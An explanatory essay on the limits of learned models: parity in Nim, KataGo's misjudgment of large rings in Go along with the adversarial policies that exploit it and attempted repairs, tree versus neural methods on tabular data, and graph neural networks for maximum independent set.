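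A small network can in fact play a small game of Nim perfectly. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had a language model write out every weight of a network by reasoning from the rules, without any training data. For two bits $a$ and $b$, two hidden units are enough to compute their XOR:

$$a \oplus b = \max(0,\,a+b) - 2\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

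A network built from such units, with 4,323 parameters, makes the right move in every position of a three-heap game. An LSTM layer with 128 hidden units has more than 65,000 weights. So on small boards, as with the random parities, the second of the five conditions fails, not the first.

### Computing parity in steps

A network doesn't have to compute the nim-sum all at once. It can start with $s = 0$ and update it one heap at a time:

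$$s \leftarrow s \oplus x_i$$

Each update involves only pairs of bits, and after 20 updates $s$ is the nim-sum of 20 heaps. Riis proves that a simple recurrent network, which applies the same calculation at every step, can do this and then choose a winning move, but he did not train one.

Zhou and Riis trained a recurrent network, but it didn't learn the running total. Its training targets were the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game, and neither specifies what the memory should contain halfway through the board. They also point to PonderNet, a network that sets its own number of computation steps. It learned parity almost perfectly but failed on inputs longer than those in its training data. So a network with enough steps available can learn parity through training, but it may not learn the general rule.

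Whole games can also serve as the intermediate steps. If both players always take one counter, the game lasts as many moves as there are counters, so the first player wins when the total is odd. The last binary digit of the nim-sum is 1 in exactly the same cases. The position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 has 23 counters, and its nim-sum is 11, or 1011 in binary, which ends in 1. Similar rules, in which the players take 2, 4 or 8 counters whenever they can, give the other digits.

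Riis trained a network to imitate four of these rules for games with 20 heaps. He then tested whether the results of the imitated games could distinguish won positions from lost ones. Accuracy on 2,000 positions was 76.8% with only the first rule and 100% with all four. The network still got the results of two of the rules wrong in about a quarter of positions, but these errors never changed the final answer. As with KataGo's ownership targets, a person who knew the solution had chosen the intermediate results the network should learn.

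A suitable prior can also help. The learner in *p-adic Manifold Learning and Benchmark Tasks from Impartial Games* (2026) treats two numbers as close if their last binary digits agree. This suits Nim because the last few binary digits of the nim-sum depend only on the last few binary digits of each heap's size. The paper reports high performance at recognising positions with a nim-sum of zero in games with three heaps of up to 1,023 counters.

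### Scale, and a test on other games

Zhou and Riis ran their simulations on eight processors, with far less computing power than KataGo had. They tried adding LSTM layers, which made training less stable, but they did not try networks that ignore the order of the heaps. They also say they were not trying to prove that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim. A larger run could probably master seven heaps, if only by visiting most of the 645,120 positions. That approach soon becomes impractical with more heaps, because an eighth heap, with up to 15 counters, multiplies the number of positions by 16.

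Nobody seems to have repeated the Nim experiments, but Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, ran similar ones on Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. The researchers compared the program's moves with those of an exact solver in 60 games per board, all from the standard starting position.

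| Training method | Optimal moves, 9 × 10 board | Optimal moves, 10 × 11 board |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlphaZero method | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| With recent positions as extra inputs | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| With solver-made labels | 94.8% | 100% |

The standard program got the first move wrong in every game. On square boards it played perfectly in the games the researchers examined, perhaps because those boards have an easy winning strategy. The player leaves only the top row and the left column, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side.

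Showing the network recent positions didn't help. Kong and colleagues note that a move in Chomp changes the position less locally than a move in Nim, so the difference between two positions doesn't reveal the answer. Their program also had to learn from its own games, in which the previous position was often not a lost one, whereas in Riis's examples it always was.

The solver-made labels worked much better, though they changed only the loss and the network still received the raw board. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), a press release about the Nim study, suggests that impartial games "often need analytic representations, not pattern learning". The Chomp results don't fit this very well, since better labels were enough for perfect games on the larger board without changing the representation. But these labels came from a program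 that had already solved the game. The network was also a champion rather than an expert on that board, since it found an optimal move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions.

Kong and colleagues also tested Connect Four, which is not an impartial game. The standard program chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time and played no perfect games out of 60. With solver-made labels, it chose an optimal move 84.9% of the time but still played no perfect games. Small AlphaZero-style programs therefore fall short of perfect play in other kinds of games too, so parity probably explains only part of the failure in Nim.

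## Go: encircled groups that strong programs misjudge

The networks that failed at Nim were small and had little training. KataGo has had years of training and plays Go far better than any person. Yet it badly misjudges one kind of position that a beginner can learn to handle, in which its own stones form a large ring.

### Counting liberties exactly

In one example, Black has stones on all 20 border points of a rectangle in the middle of the board, seven points wide and five high. White has filled the space inside, except for the second and fourth points of its middle row.

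```
B B B B B B B
B W W W W W B
B W . W . W B
B W W W W W B
B B B B B B B
```

Black's stones form a single group with 24 liberties, which are the empty points next to it: seven above, seven below and five on each side. If White fills all 24, White captures the whole ring. White's group has only two liberties, but Black can never capture it. A black stone on either point would have no liberties, so Black would have to fill both points at once. Go players call such points eyes, and a group with two of them is safe.

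A short routine counts the liberties of any group:

```
def liberties(stone):
    group, empty, to_check = {stone}, set(), [stone]
    while to_check:
        for p in neighbours(to_check.pop()):
            if colour(p) == "empty":
                empty.add(p)
            elif colour(p) == colour(stone) and p not in group:
                group.add(p)
                to_check.append(p)
    return len(empty)
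```

The routine starts from one stone, follows the connections to the others, and collects the empty points along the way. The set `group` records every stone the routine has reached, so it never goes around a ring twice. Because `empty` is also a set, a point that touches two stones counts only once. The count is therefore exact for every shape.

### An opponent trained against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a network to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well. The training resembled KataGo's own, except that the network played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as their network improved.

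The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second opponent against the restricted program. The second opponent lets KataGo build a ring around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the ring.

Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of lines of play the program tries before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. KataGo lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits and 72% of 50 with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

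The opponent is a poor player and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other programs have the same weakness. With no further training, the opponent won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have since used rings to beat several more programs.

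For most of a typical lost game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture. This probably explains why search helps so little. Capturing the ring in the diagram takes 24 white moves, so a search that stops well short of that reaches only positions that the same network misjudges. KataGo's handwritten liberty inputs don't help much either, because they stop at three liberties. They are the same for a ring with 24 liberties as for one with eight, and by the time a ring is down to three, it is probably too late to save it.

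### Average strength and worst-case errors

David Wu, KataGo's developer, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". These are different quantities. Write $e(x)$ for the network's error in position $x$ and $p(x)$ for how often that position occurs in self-play. Training reduces

$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$$

whereas an opponent can look for the position with the largest $e(x)$ that it is able to reach, however small $p(x)$ is.

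In comments on the 2023 blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. If they occurred in one game in 1,000, and KataGo lost all of these games instead of half, its overall score would fall by 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of an Elo point. This drop would be too small to detect reliably even in a match of 60,000 games. But an opponent that could produce a ring in nearly every game would almost always win.

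Self-play does little to correct the error because both sides share it. The side that could capture the ring rates the position as lost and avoids it, so such positions stay rare. KataGo's high rating therefore doesn't make it a champion in the Nim study's sense.

### Attempted repairs

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

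Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of repair in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), training new opponents against each repaired program.

| Repair | How the new opponent won | Program's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
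| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

For the second repair, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of its games against each opponent at 256 visits, but the next opponent usually found another ring that beat it. People find the different rings about equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle some of them helped the network little with the others.

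The repairs increased the computation needed for an attack. The opponent that won 42% of its games needed 26% of the computation used to train the program it was attacking. The opponent that built long rings needed less than 5%, but it rarely won once KataGo searched more.

In the "gift" in the table, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and then can't recapture because the move would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo has a handwritten input for this rule, but it marks only moves that are illegal in the current position, and KataGo makes its mistake before the recapture becomes illegal. The consequences follow within a few moves, so extra search prevents this loss more easily than the loss of a ring.

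For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch on its own self-play games. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans, or just short of superhuman according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It won two of three games against professionals. With twice as much search, it still lost 78% of its games to an opponent trained against it. Even the original opponent, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

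### Local counting, rare shapes or the architecture

In comments on the blog post, Wu also offers an explanation for the error. In a network built from 3 × 3 filters, each layer can move information only to neighbouring points. An easy way to count liberties is for each stone to add its own to a running total and pass it along the group. This works for a line of stones or a group that branches, but in a ring the totals come back to where they started, and the network counts the same liberties again.

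The diagram shows how large the error could become. Each corner stone of the black ring touches two liberties, and every other stone touches one. If each stone passes totals in both directions, the totals have gone all the way round after 20 steps. A stone on one of the sides then receives 24 from each direction and adds its own liberty, for a total of 49. If a white stone replaces another side stone, the totals stop there and the same method gives 23, which is correct.

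The exact routine avoids double counting because it records which stones it has visited. A network would have to pass on that record as well as the totals. This uses more of its capacity, is harder to learn, and almost never improves the result in ordinary games.

If Wu is right, the error should depend on whether the ring is closed, and he found that it does. The misjudgment disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Small rings cause no trouble, presumably because a few layers can cover the whole shape and training includes many examples. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differ by one stone, which closes the ring. The activations differed greatly in a few parts of layer 26, but not in the layer before. Training on ring positions changed the same parts in a similar way. This suggests that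 those parts are involved in the error, but not that they compute a running total. Wu was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, though he had no direct evidence of the method the network uses.

A second explanation is that rings are too rare in self-play. If so, adding ring positions to training should help, and programs with other architectures should make the same mistake. Both predictions held. KataGo's judgments of many ring positions changed greatly within two months of the first additions. But rarity alone doesn't explain why training on some rings helped so little with others. A network that had learned the exact rule would handle them all. The fourth of the five conditions seems to have failed, because a shortcut and the correct rule agree on almost all the data and the prior favours the shortcut.

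The third explanation is that convolution causes the error. If so, a transformer should not have the problem, since each point can receive information from every other point in a single layer. The vision transformer makes the error too, so convolution is not a necessary cause. Convolution could still make the error worse, or the transformer could have learned a faulty shortcut of its own, because it still has to work out which stones are connected. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They suggest self-play training as a likely remaining cause, but allow that the weakness could come from deep learning more generally.

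An experiment with a mixed network suggests that this weakness depends on architecture and can arise without self-play. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained two networks on the same million games between strong human amateurs. One had ten convolutional blocks, and the other had seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Each then played the original opponent 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The opponent won 70.4% of its games against the convolutional network but only 23.9% against the mixed one. Since both networks learned from the same games, the difference must come from their architecture.

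The mixed network also played better, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*).

However, nobody trained a new opponent against the mixed network, and every repair that Tseng and colleagues tested also looked good against old opponents. The network also hadn't really learned to judge rings. When it predicted who would own each point at the end, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, its mean squared error in the ring positions was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. Always predicting 0, for "undecided", would give an error of about 1.

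Neither network had trained on self-play, yet the convolutional one lost most of its games. It was much weaker than KataGo, so some of those losses may have had other causes. Still, large rings are rare in human games too, and that rarity fits the results better than a problem specific to self-play does.

KataGo itself now has transformer networks. In summer 2026, the Go analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that it had adopted the strongest of them. It reported significantly better analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The announcement doesn't mention rings, and nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained opponent.

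### Why an exact count would not be enough

It would be easy to run the liberty routine on every group and give KataGo the exact counts as inputs. This would prevent miscounting, but liberty counts alone don't determine which groups live. In the diagram, White can capture the group with 24 liberties, while Black can't capture the group with two.

A surrounded group survives if it can form two eyes, connect to a safe group, or capture some of the stones around it before it is captured. In a simple race to capture, a surrounded ring with eight liberties beats a surrounding group with six but loses to one with ten. The network therefore has to compare the liberties of the right groups and judge whether either side can escape or make eyes.

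KataGo has a handwritten input that marks areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing. It would mark White's group in the diagram, but it works only once the eyes are complete. In the middle of a fight, what usually matters is whether a group can still make eyes, and working that out generally takes game-tree search rather than a few lines of code. Even a network given exact liberty counts would have to learn how they affect whether a ring survives, from games in which large rings hardly ever occur.

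## Tables of data: neural networks against decision trees

In Go boards and photographs, neighbouring points belong together. In a table of data, each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a quantity that somebody chose to record, such as age or blood pressure. Neighbouring columns need not be related, and rearranging them doesn't change what the table records, whereas rearranging the pixels of a photograph destroys the image. The prior built into convolution, that neighbouring inputs are related, is therefore no use here. Unlike a single pixel, which hardly helps anyone recognise a cat, a column also has a meaning of its own and can be informative by itself, as when a passenger's age determines their fare.

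For years, gradient-boosted trees were the best predictors for most tables of data. They add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

### How a tree cuts a column

Suppose a program has to predict train fares from these four passengers:

| Age | Railcard | Fare |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No | 5 |
| 15 | Yes | 3 |
| 16 | No | 10 |
| 40 | Yes | 8 |

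The program tries every possible cut on every column, predicts the average fare on each side, and keeps the cut with the smallest squared error. With no cut it predicts 6.5 for everyone, and the squared errors add up to 29. Separating railcard holders from the others lowers this to 25. Separating passengers of 15 and under from those of 16 and over lowers it to 4, so the first tree makes that cut and predicts 4 for the younger pair and 9 for the older. This leaves errors of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The second tree is fitted to these errors and cuts on the railcard, adding 1 for passengers without one and subtracting 1 for those with one. The sum of the two trees is exact. (Real systems use hundreds of larger trees and add only a fraction of each one's correction.)

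The program learned during training that fares change at 16, so "aged 16 or over" is as much a learned feature as the output of a hidden unit. Trees and networks both learn features, and both build them from columns that people defined, but their priors differ. A tree's cut uses one column and changes the prediction abruptly, whereas a hidden unit starts with random weights on all the columns and its output changes gradually.

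A network can represent the jump too. If $a$ is the age, then

$$5\max(0,\,a-15) - 5\max(0,\,a-16)$$

is 0 up to the age of 15 and 5 from 16 onwards. But training has to place two steep units exactly a year apart. Programmers usually rescale columns so that their typical spread is 1, and if the ages have a spread of 20 years, a slope of 5 per year becomes a slope of 100. Gradient descent from small weights reaches gentle slopes long before that.

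### Three experiments on the two priors

In 2022 trees were still clearly ahead of neural networks. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three kinds of tree ensemble with four kinds of network on 45 datasets, mostly with 10,000 training rows or fewer. The researchers tried about 400 settings per dataset, and the trees did better regardless of how many of these settings each model was allowed. Most of the gap remained when they used only numerical columns. They left out datasets in which the answer follows exactly from the columns, including those about chess and poker, so their results don't apply to problems like Nim.

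To find out why, they altered the data in ways that should favor one prior over the other. First, they smoothed the answers in the training set so that similar rows had similar answers. Even slight smoothing clearly lowered the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks. The networks had evidently not been learning the irregular patterns that the smoothing removed.

The second experiment tested the effect of useless columns, which are common in tables. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted up to half of the columns, starting with the least important. Deleting them also narrowed the gap between trees and a plain layered network, while adding columns of random noise widened it. A tree ignores a column unless splitting on it lowers the error, whereas a plain network has to learn from a limited number of rows to shrink every weight on a useless column.

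The third experiment was the most revealing. The researchers rotated the data, replacing the columns with mixtures of them. With two columns $x$ and $y$, a rotation by 45° gives

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}$$

The rotation loses no information, since $x = (u+v)/\sqrt2$. But a cut on $x$ is now a diagonal line in $u$ and $v$, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of small cuts. A plain network isn't affected, because rotating a hidden unit's weights along with the inputs leaves its weighted sum unchanged, and its random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

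After the rotation, the plain network was as accurate as before, every other model was less accurate, and the networks were more accurate than the trees. The trees' lead had therefore depended on the columns people chose. Grinsztajn and colleagues connect this with an earlier theorem by Andrew Ng. In the worst case, a learner that rotation doesn't affect needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Such a learner must rediscover which directions in the data are the original columns before it can discard the useless ones.

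The networks could represent good functions, so the unmet condition was the fourth of the five. Datasets of 10,000 rows or fewer were too small to make up for an unsuitable prior.

### How ordinary networks caught up

By 2025, well-tuned networks had caught up with boosted trees. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, including only 12 of those that Grinsztajn and colleagues had used. They rejected the rest as duplicates, artificial problems or otherwise unsuitable. When they tuned each type of model and averaged the predictions of several versions with different settings, the best ordinary networks equalled or beat boosted trees.

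Averaging helps most models, but tree methods already combine many trees, so the 2022 experiments largely compared ensembles of trees with single networks. Grinsztajn and colleagues considered this and thought the trees themselves mattered more than combining them. The later results suggest that combining mattered more than they thought. Combining networks also now takes less computation. *TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) introduced a single network that imitates many networks and shares most of its weights among them.

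On small datasets, a third kind of model did best of all, without any tuning.

### A prior written as a generator of tables

That third kind of model began with TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its developers train a network once, on artificial tables, and it then makes predictions on a new table without further training. The first version could handle at most 1,000 training rows and 100 columns, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), but some later ones accept a million rows. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that such networks train on millions of artificial tables, and Google's TabFM learned from hundreds of millions.

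A program generates each table by drawing a random diagram of causes and effects, in which every quantity is a noisy random function of the quantities that point to it. The program uses some of these quantities as the columns and another as the answer, hides the rest, and then samples the rows. During training, the network receives some rows with their answers and predicts the answers for others. The loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gave to the right answer.

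A much simpler generator shows what the network learns from this. Suppose every table has two yes-or-no columns. The generator picks one of them at random, copies it into the answer, and then flips 10% of the answers. The network now receives this table:

| Railcard | Window seat | Reduced fare |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | ? |

If the answer copies the railcard column, none of the three known answers was flipped, which has a probability of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If it copies the window-seat column, the second answer was flipped, which has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.081$. The generator picks both columns equally often, so the probability that the railcard decides is $0.729/(0.729+0.081) = 0.9$. The last passenger has a window seat but no railcard. The probability of a reduced fare is therefore

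$$0.9\times0.1 + 0.1\times0.9 = 0.18$$

For a general rule $\phi$ and known rows $D$, the same calculation is

$$p(y^*\mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^*\mid x^*,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic generator, but the training loss pushes the network towards the same number. Of all the generated tables that contain exactly these rows, 18% have "yes" as the missing answer. The average loss on these tables, $-0.18\log q - 0.82\log(1-q)$, is smallest when $q$, the probability the network gives to "yes", is 0.18. *TabCUQ* (2026) points out that a real network may still miss the ideal prediction, because its size and training are limited and the optimisation is imperfect.

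The steps inside a real network look quite different from this sum. Seldon-Mini, a model with 27 million weights that the company Neuralk-AI describes in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), makes a prediction as follows:

1. It turns each cell of the table into a list of numbers and, in rows with a known answer, adds that answer to every cell.
2. In alternating layers, cells exchange information with others in the same column and then with others in the same row.
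3. It condenses each row into a single list of numbers.
4. In further layers, the new row collects information from the rows with known answers.
5. It outputs a probability for each possible answer.

No weights change during these steps. The program runs them four times on rearranged versions of the table and averages the results.

In the small example, the network has learned to give little weight to a useless column. Plain networks did this badly in 2022. The network learned it from other tables, so it doesn't need many rows of the new table.

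### The leaderboards in 2026

TabArena is also a public leaderboard where anyone can submit a model. On 16 November 2026 it had 109 entries, and pre-trained models held the top places, with LimiX-2 first and Nvidia's Kumo-Tabular second. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *TabAbax* where boosted trees stood on the leaderboard slightly earlier. They also cover BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets.

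| Model | Type | TabArena Elo | BeyondArena Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Pre-trained | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| Causilo | Pre-trained | 1,780 | 1,329 |
| TabICLv2 | Pre-trained | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,113 |

The two scales have different zero points, so only differences within a column are meaningful. TabFM's lead of 370 points over LightGBM on TabArena corresponds to winning 89% of comparisons. On BeyondArena its lead is 124 points, which corresponds to winning 67%. Part of the drop may be due to scoring, because a model that can't process a table receives the score of an untuned random forest, an older and weaker tree method.

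The rest comes from the data. TabArena includes only datasets whose rows can appropriately be split at random into training and test sets. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. *Beyond IID* (2026), by Lennart Purucker and colleagues, introduced BeyondArena, which adds two other kinds of data. A bank trying to stop fraud has to predict future transactions from past ones, so the test rows must come later than the training rows. A hospital may want to use a model trained only on other hospitals' data, so all the rows from one hospital must be on the same side of the split. The researchers call this second kind of data grouped.

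The researchers compared three pre-trained models with eight others. On half of the datasets, the pre-trained models were significantly better than the rest, and on another fifth, at least one of them matched the best rival. The pre-trained models did worse on grouped data, data ordered in time, and tables with many rows or columns. But these categories overlap. 57% of the datasets ordered in time had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, only two significantly hurt the pre-trained models: grouped data and more than 100,000 rows.

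The weakness on grouped data is to be expected from how the generators work. In the basic method that *TabCUQ* describes, the program draws a single rule for each table and then draws every row independently from it. A network trained this way has never had to predict for a hospital that differs from those in its known rows. Size is a separate problem, because a network that has to process the known rows to predict new ones needs a lot of computation for very large tables. Such tables also contain enough data for a model trained on the table itself to overcome a less suitable prior, as vision transformers did with 303 million images.

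Trees don't always win, either. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on its latest TabPFN model, the company Prior Labs found that ordinary networks, tuned and averaged, did best on grouped data, data ordered in time and large tables. On grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rival. But Prior Labs was testing its own model, and on some of these tables it gave the model the column that identifies the group, which BeyondArena's standard procedure removes. *Beyond IID* had already found that removing this column put an earlier TabPFN at a disadvantage. Several of that benchmark's authors also work for Prior Labs or helped to build the models in it, although its main finding is unfavourable to pre-trained models.

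### Columns made by experts

Benchmarks usually give every model the same columns with minimal preparation, but people who work with tables generally add columns computed from the existing ones, such as a transaction's amount divided by the customer's average. Like Stockfish's threat inputs, these columns add no new information but make the existing information easier to use.

Expert-made columns can change which model looks best. *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues, 2024) tests their effect on ten datasets from Kaggle, a website that runs prediction competitions. The researchers recreated the columns from one leading solution for each dataset, trained boosted trees and networks with and without them, and submitted the predictions to Kaggle for scoring. On average, every model gained more from these columns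 than from tuning. The ranking changed considerably, and the gaps between models shrank. CatBoost, a version of boosted trees, was clearly ahead without the columns but lost its lead with them.

CatBoost had been ahead because it already computes some of these columns itself. In one competition, XGBoost beat only 40% of entrants with its usual treatment of categories, but it beat 99% when the researchers replaced each category with the average target value among its training rows. CatBoost was at the top either way. Its apparent advantage as a learning method therefore came partly from handwritten features built into the program. Kaggle leaderboard positions exaggerate such differences because many entries have nearly the same score, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs. Still, the pattern held across both trees and networks.

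Pre-trained models seem to need less feature engineering. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 26 ways of transforming or adding columns on 13 small datasets from TabArena. For each dataset, they recorded the gain from the one that worked best.

| Model family and task | Median best gain, earliest version | Median best gain, latest version |
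|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, classification | 1.21 points | 0.25 points |
| TabPFN, numerical prediction | 2.06% lower error | 0.19% lower error |
| TabICL, classification | 0.73 points | 0.10 points |

Points are measured on a 0-to-100 accuracy scale. Even these figures are too high, because the researchers picked the best transformation after seeing the test results. A typical transformation made no difference or made results worse, even with the earliest versions.

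One likely reason is that these networks process all the known rows at once, so they can compute something like a customer's average without being given it. But the transformations were generic, such as logarithms and products of columns, and weren't designed for those datasets by anyone who understood concrete or diabetes. The largest table also had only 1,538 rows. Tschalzev's competitions had between about 4,000 and 600,000 training rows, but the study predates the strongest pre-trained models, so it is unclear whether an expert's columns still help those models on tables of that size. Wu and colleagues also found that the latest models still improved when given extra rows from related datasets, although they could test this on only three tables.

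### Is the generator hand-crafted?

People no longer write the features, but they still write the program that generates the tables, and its details matter. Cheng and colleagues kept the design of TabICLv2 and changed only its generator. They drew the random functions from a wider range, made some answers much rarer than others, corrected a mismatch in how the program encoded categories, and stopped it from distorting numerical answers after computing them. The new generator raised the model's Elo from 1,688 to 1,916 on TabArena's 13 datasets with numerical answers, but by only 12 points on the 38 classification datasets. Cheng and colleagues think the gain on numerical answers came largely from removing the distortion, but they made all the changes together, so the experiment can't confirm this.

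Developers have also built the trees' prior into the generators that make artificial tables. TabICL's generator computes some quantities with random ensembles of trees, so its tables contain the sharp cuts that plain networks were slow to learn. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the known rows. *Shaping the Prior* (2026), which studies the generator, warns that it can be hard to tell how much such changes help, because the second version of TabPFN changed its generator and its network design at the same time. TabPFN-3.5 also changed both at once.

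A person writes the prior by hand, and the network learns the features. In the train example, a person specified that one column decides the answer and that 10% of answers are flipped. Nobody specified how to get from three known rows to a probability of 0.18, and with a realistic generator nobody could. Writing a program that produces plausible tables is usually much easier than writing the best way of predicting from them. This approach therefore differs from Samuel's list of checkers terms, but both have the weakness that someone must notice what is missing and add it, as happened with grouped data.

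Researchers can also deliberately design a generator to leave out useful tables. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables whose columns hardly predict the answer, though they acknowledge that many real tables are like this.

Pre-trained models vary widely in how well they learn parity. Neuralk-AI tested ten of them on artificial tables of 2,000 rows in which the answer was the parity of eight yes-or-no columns, with 5% of the answers flipped. The best possible accuracy was 95.4%. Two of Neuralk-AI's own models and one from Xiaomi reached it, and TabFM came close with 93.8%. Kumo-Tabular, second on TabArena, scored 67.4%, and the other five scored between 50.8% and 63.3%. This problem is far easier than Nim. Eight bits have only 256 combinations, so each occurs about six times among the 1,600 rows with known answers, and a majority vote among matching rows would nearly always give the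 correct parity. Most of the models are apparently biased toward smoother or simpler relationships between the columns and the answer, and six matching rows were not enough to overcome that bias.

TabDPT learned such a prior from real tables instead of a handwritten generator, and in October 2026 it was about 107 Elo points ahead of tuned LightGBM on TabArena. Real tables contain patterns that no generator's author has thought of. But there are far fewer real tables than generated ones, and developers have to make sure that the training data includes none of the benchmark's tables.

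## Independent sets in graphs: learned methods against greedy rules

Unlike a table, which doesn't show which columns are related, a graph has edges that join related nodes. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edge between any two of them, and the maximum independent set problem is to find the largest such group. If each node is a talk and each edge joins two talks that clash, the solution is the largest set of talks that one person can attend. No known method solves every large graph exactly in a reasonable time, so for decades people have written rules that find large sets quickly.

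One of the simplest is the minimum-degree greedy rule. A node's degree is its number of neighbours. The rule picks a node with the lowest degree, deletes it along with its neighbours, and repeats until no nodes are left. Here the degree is a hand-crafted feature, and it is also the entire evaluation function. Take a graph with seven nodes:

| Node | Neighbours | Degree | Average degree of neighbours |
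|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 | 3.00 |
| B | A, D, E | 3 | 3.67 |
| C | A, E, F | 3 | 3.67 |
| D | B, E, F, G | 4 | 3.75 |
| E | B, C, D, F, G | 5 | 3.40 |
| F | C, D, E, G | 4 | 3.75 |
| G | D, E, F | 3 | 4.33 |

The rule picks A and deletes A, B and C. The four remaining nodes are all connected to one another, so the rule can pick only one more, say G. It ends up with two nodes, but the largest independent set has three: B, C and G.

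KaMIS, the leading classical solver, avoids this mistake in two ways. Its local search removes a node from a finished set if that makes room for two others, and here it would swap A for B and C. It also uses exact reduction rules, which shrink the graph without losing the best answer. One rule applies to a node like A, whose two neighbours have no edge between them. Some largest set must contain either A or both B and C, because a largest set with only one of B and C could swap that node for A. The rule therefore merges A, B and C into a single node X with neighbours D, E and F, and adds one to the final count. The largest set in the smaller graph is X and G, and choosing X means taking both B and C.

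### How a graph neural network scores nodes

A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates it in rounds. Chen and Li (2026), in *Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set*, write round $k$ for node $v$ as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\; \text{AGG}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\}\big)$$

AGG combines the neighbours' numbers, for instance by adding or averaging them. UPDATE is a small trained network with the same weights at every node. If every node starts with the number 1, adding the neighbours' numbers in the first round gives each node its degree. Averaging them in the second round gives the average degree of its neighbours, which is the last column of the table. After $k$ rounds, a node's numbers can depend only on nodes at most $k$ steps away.

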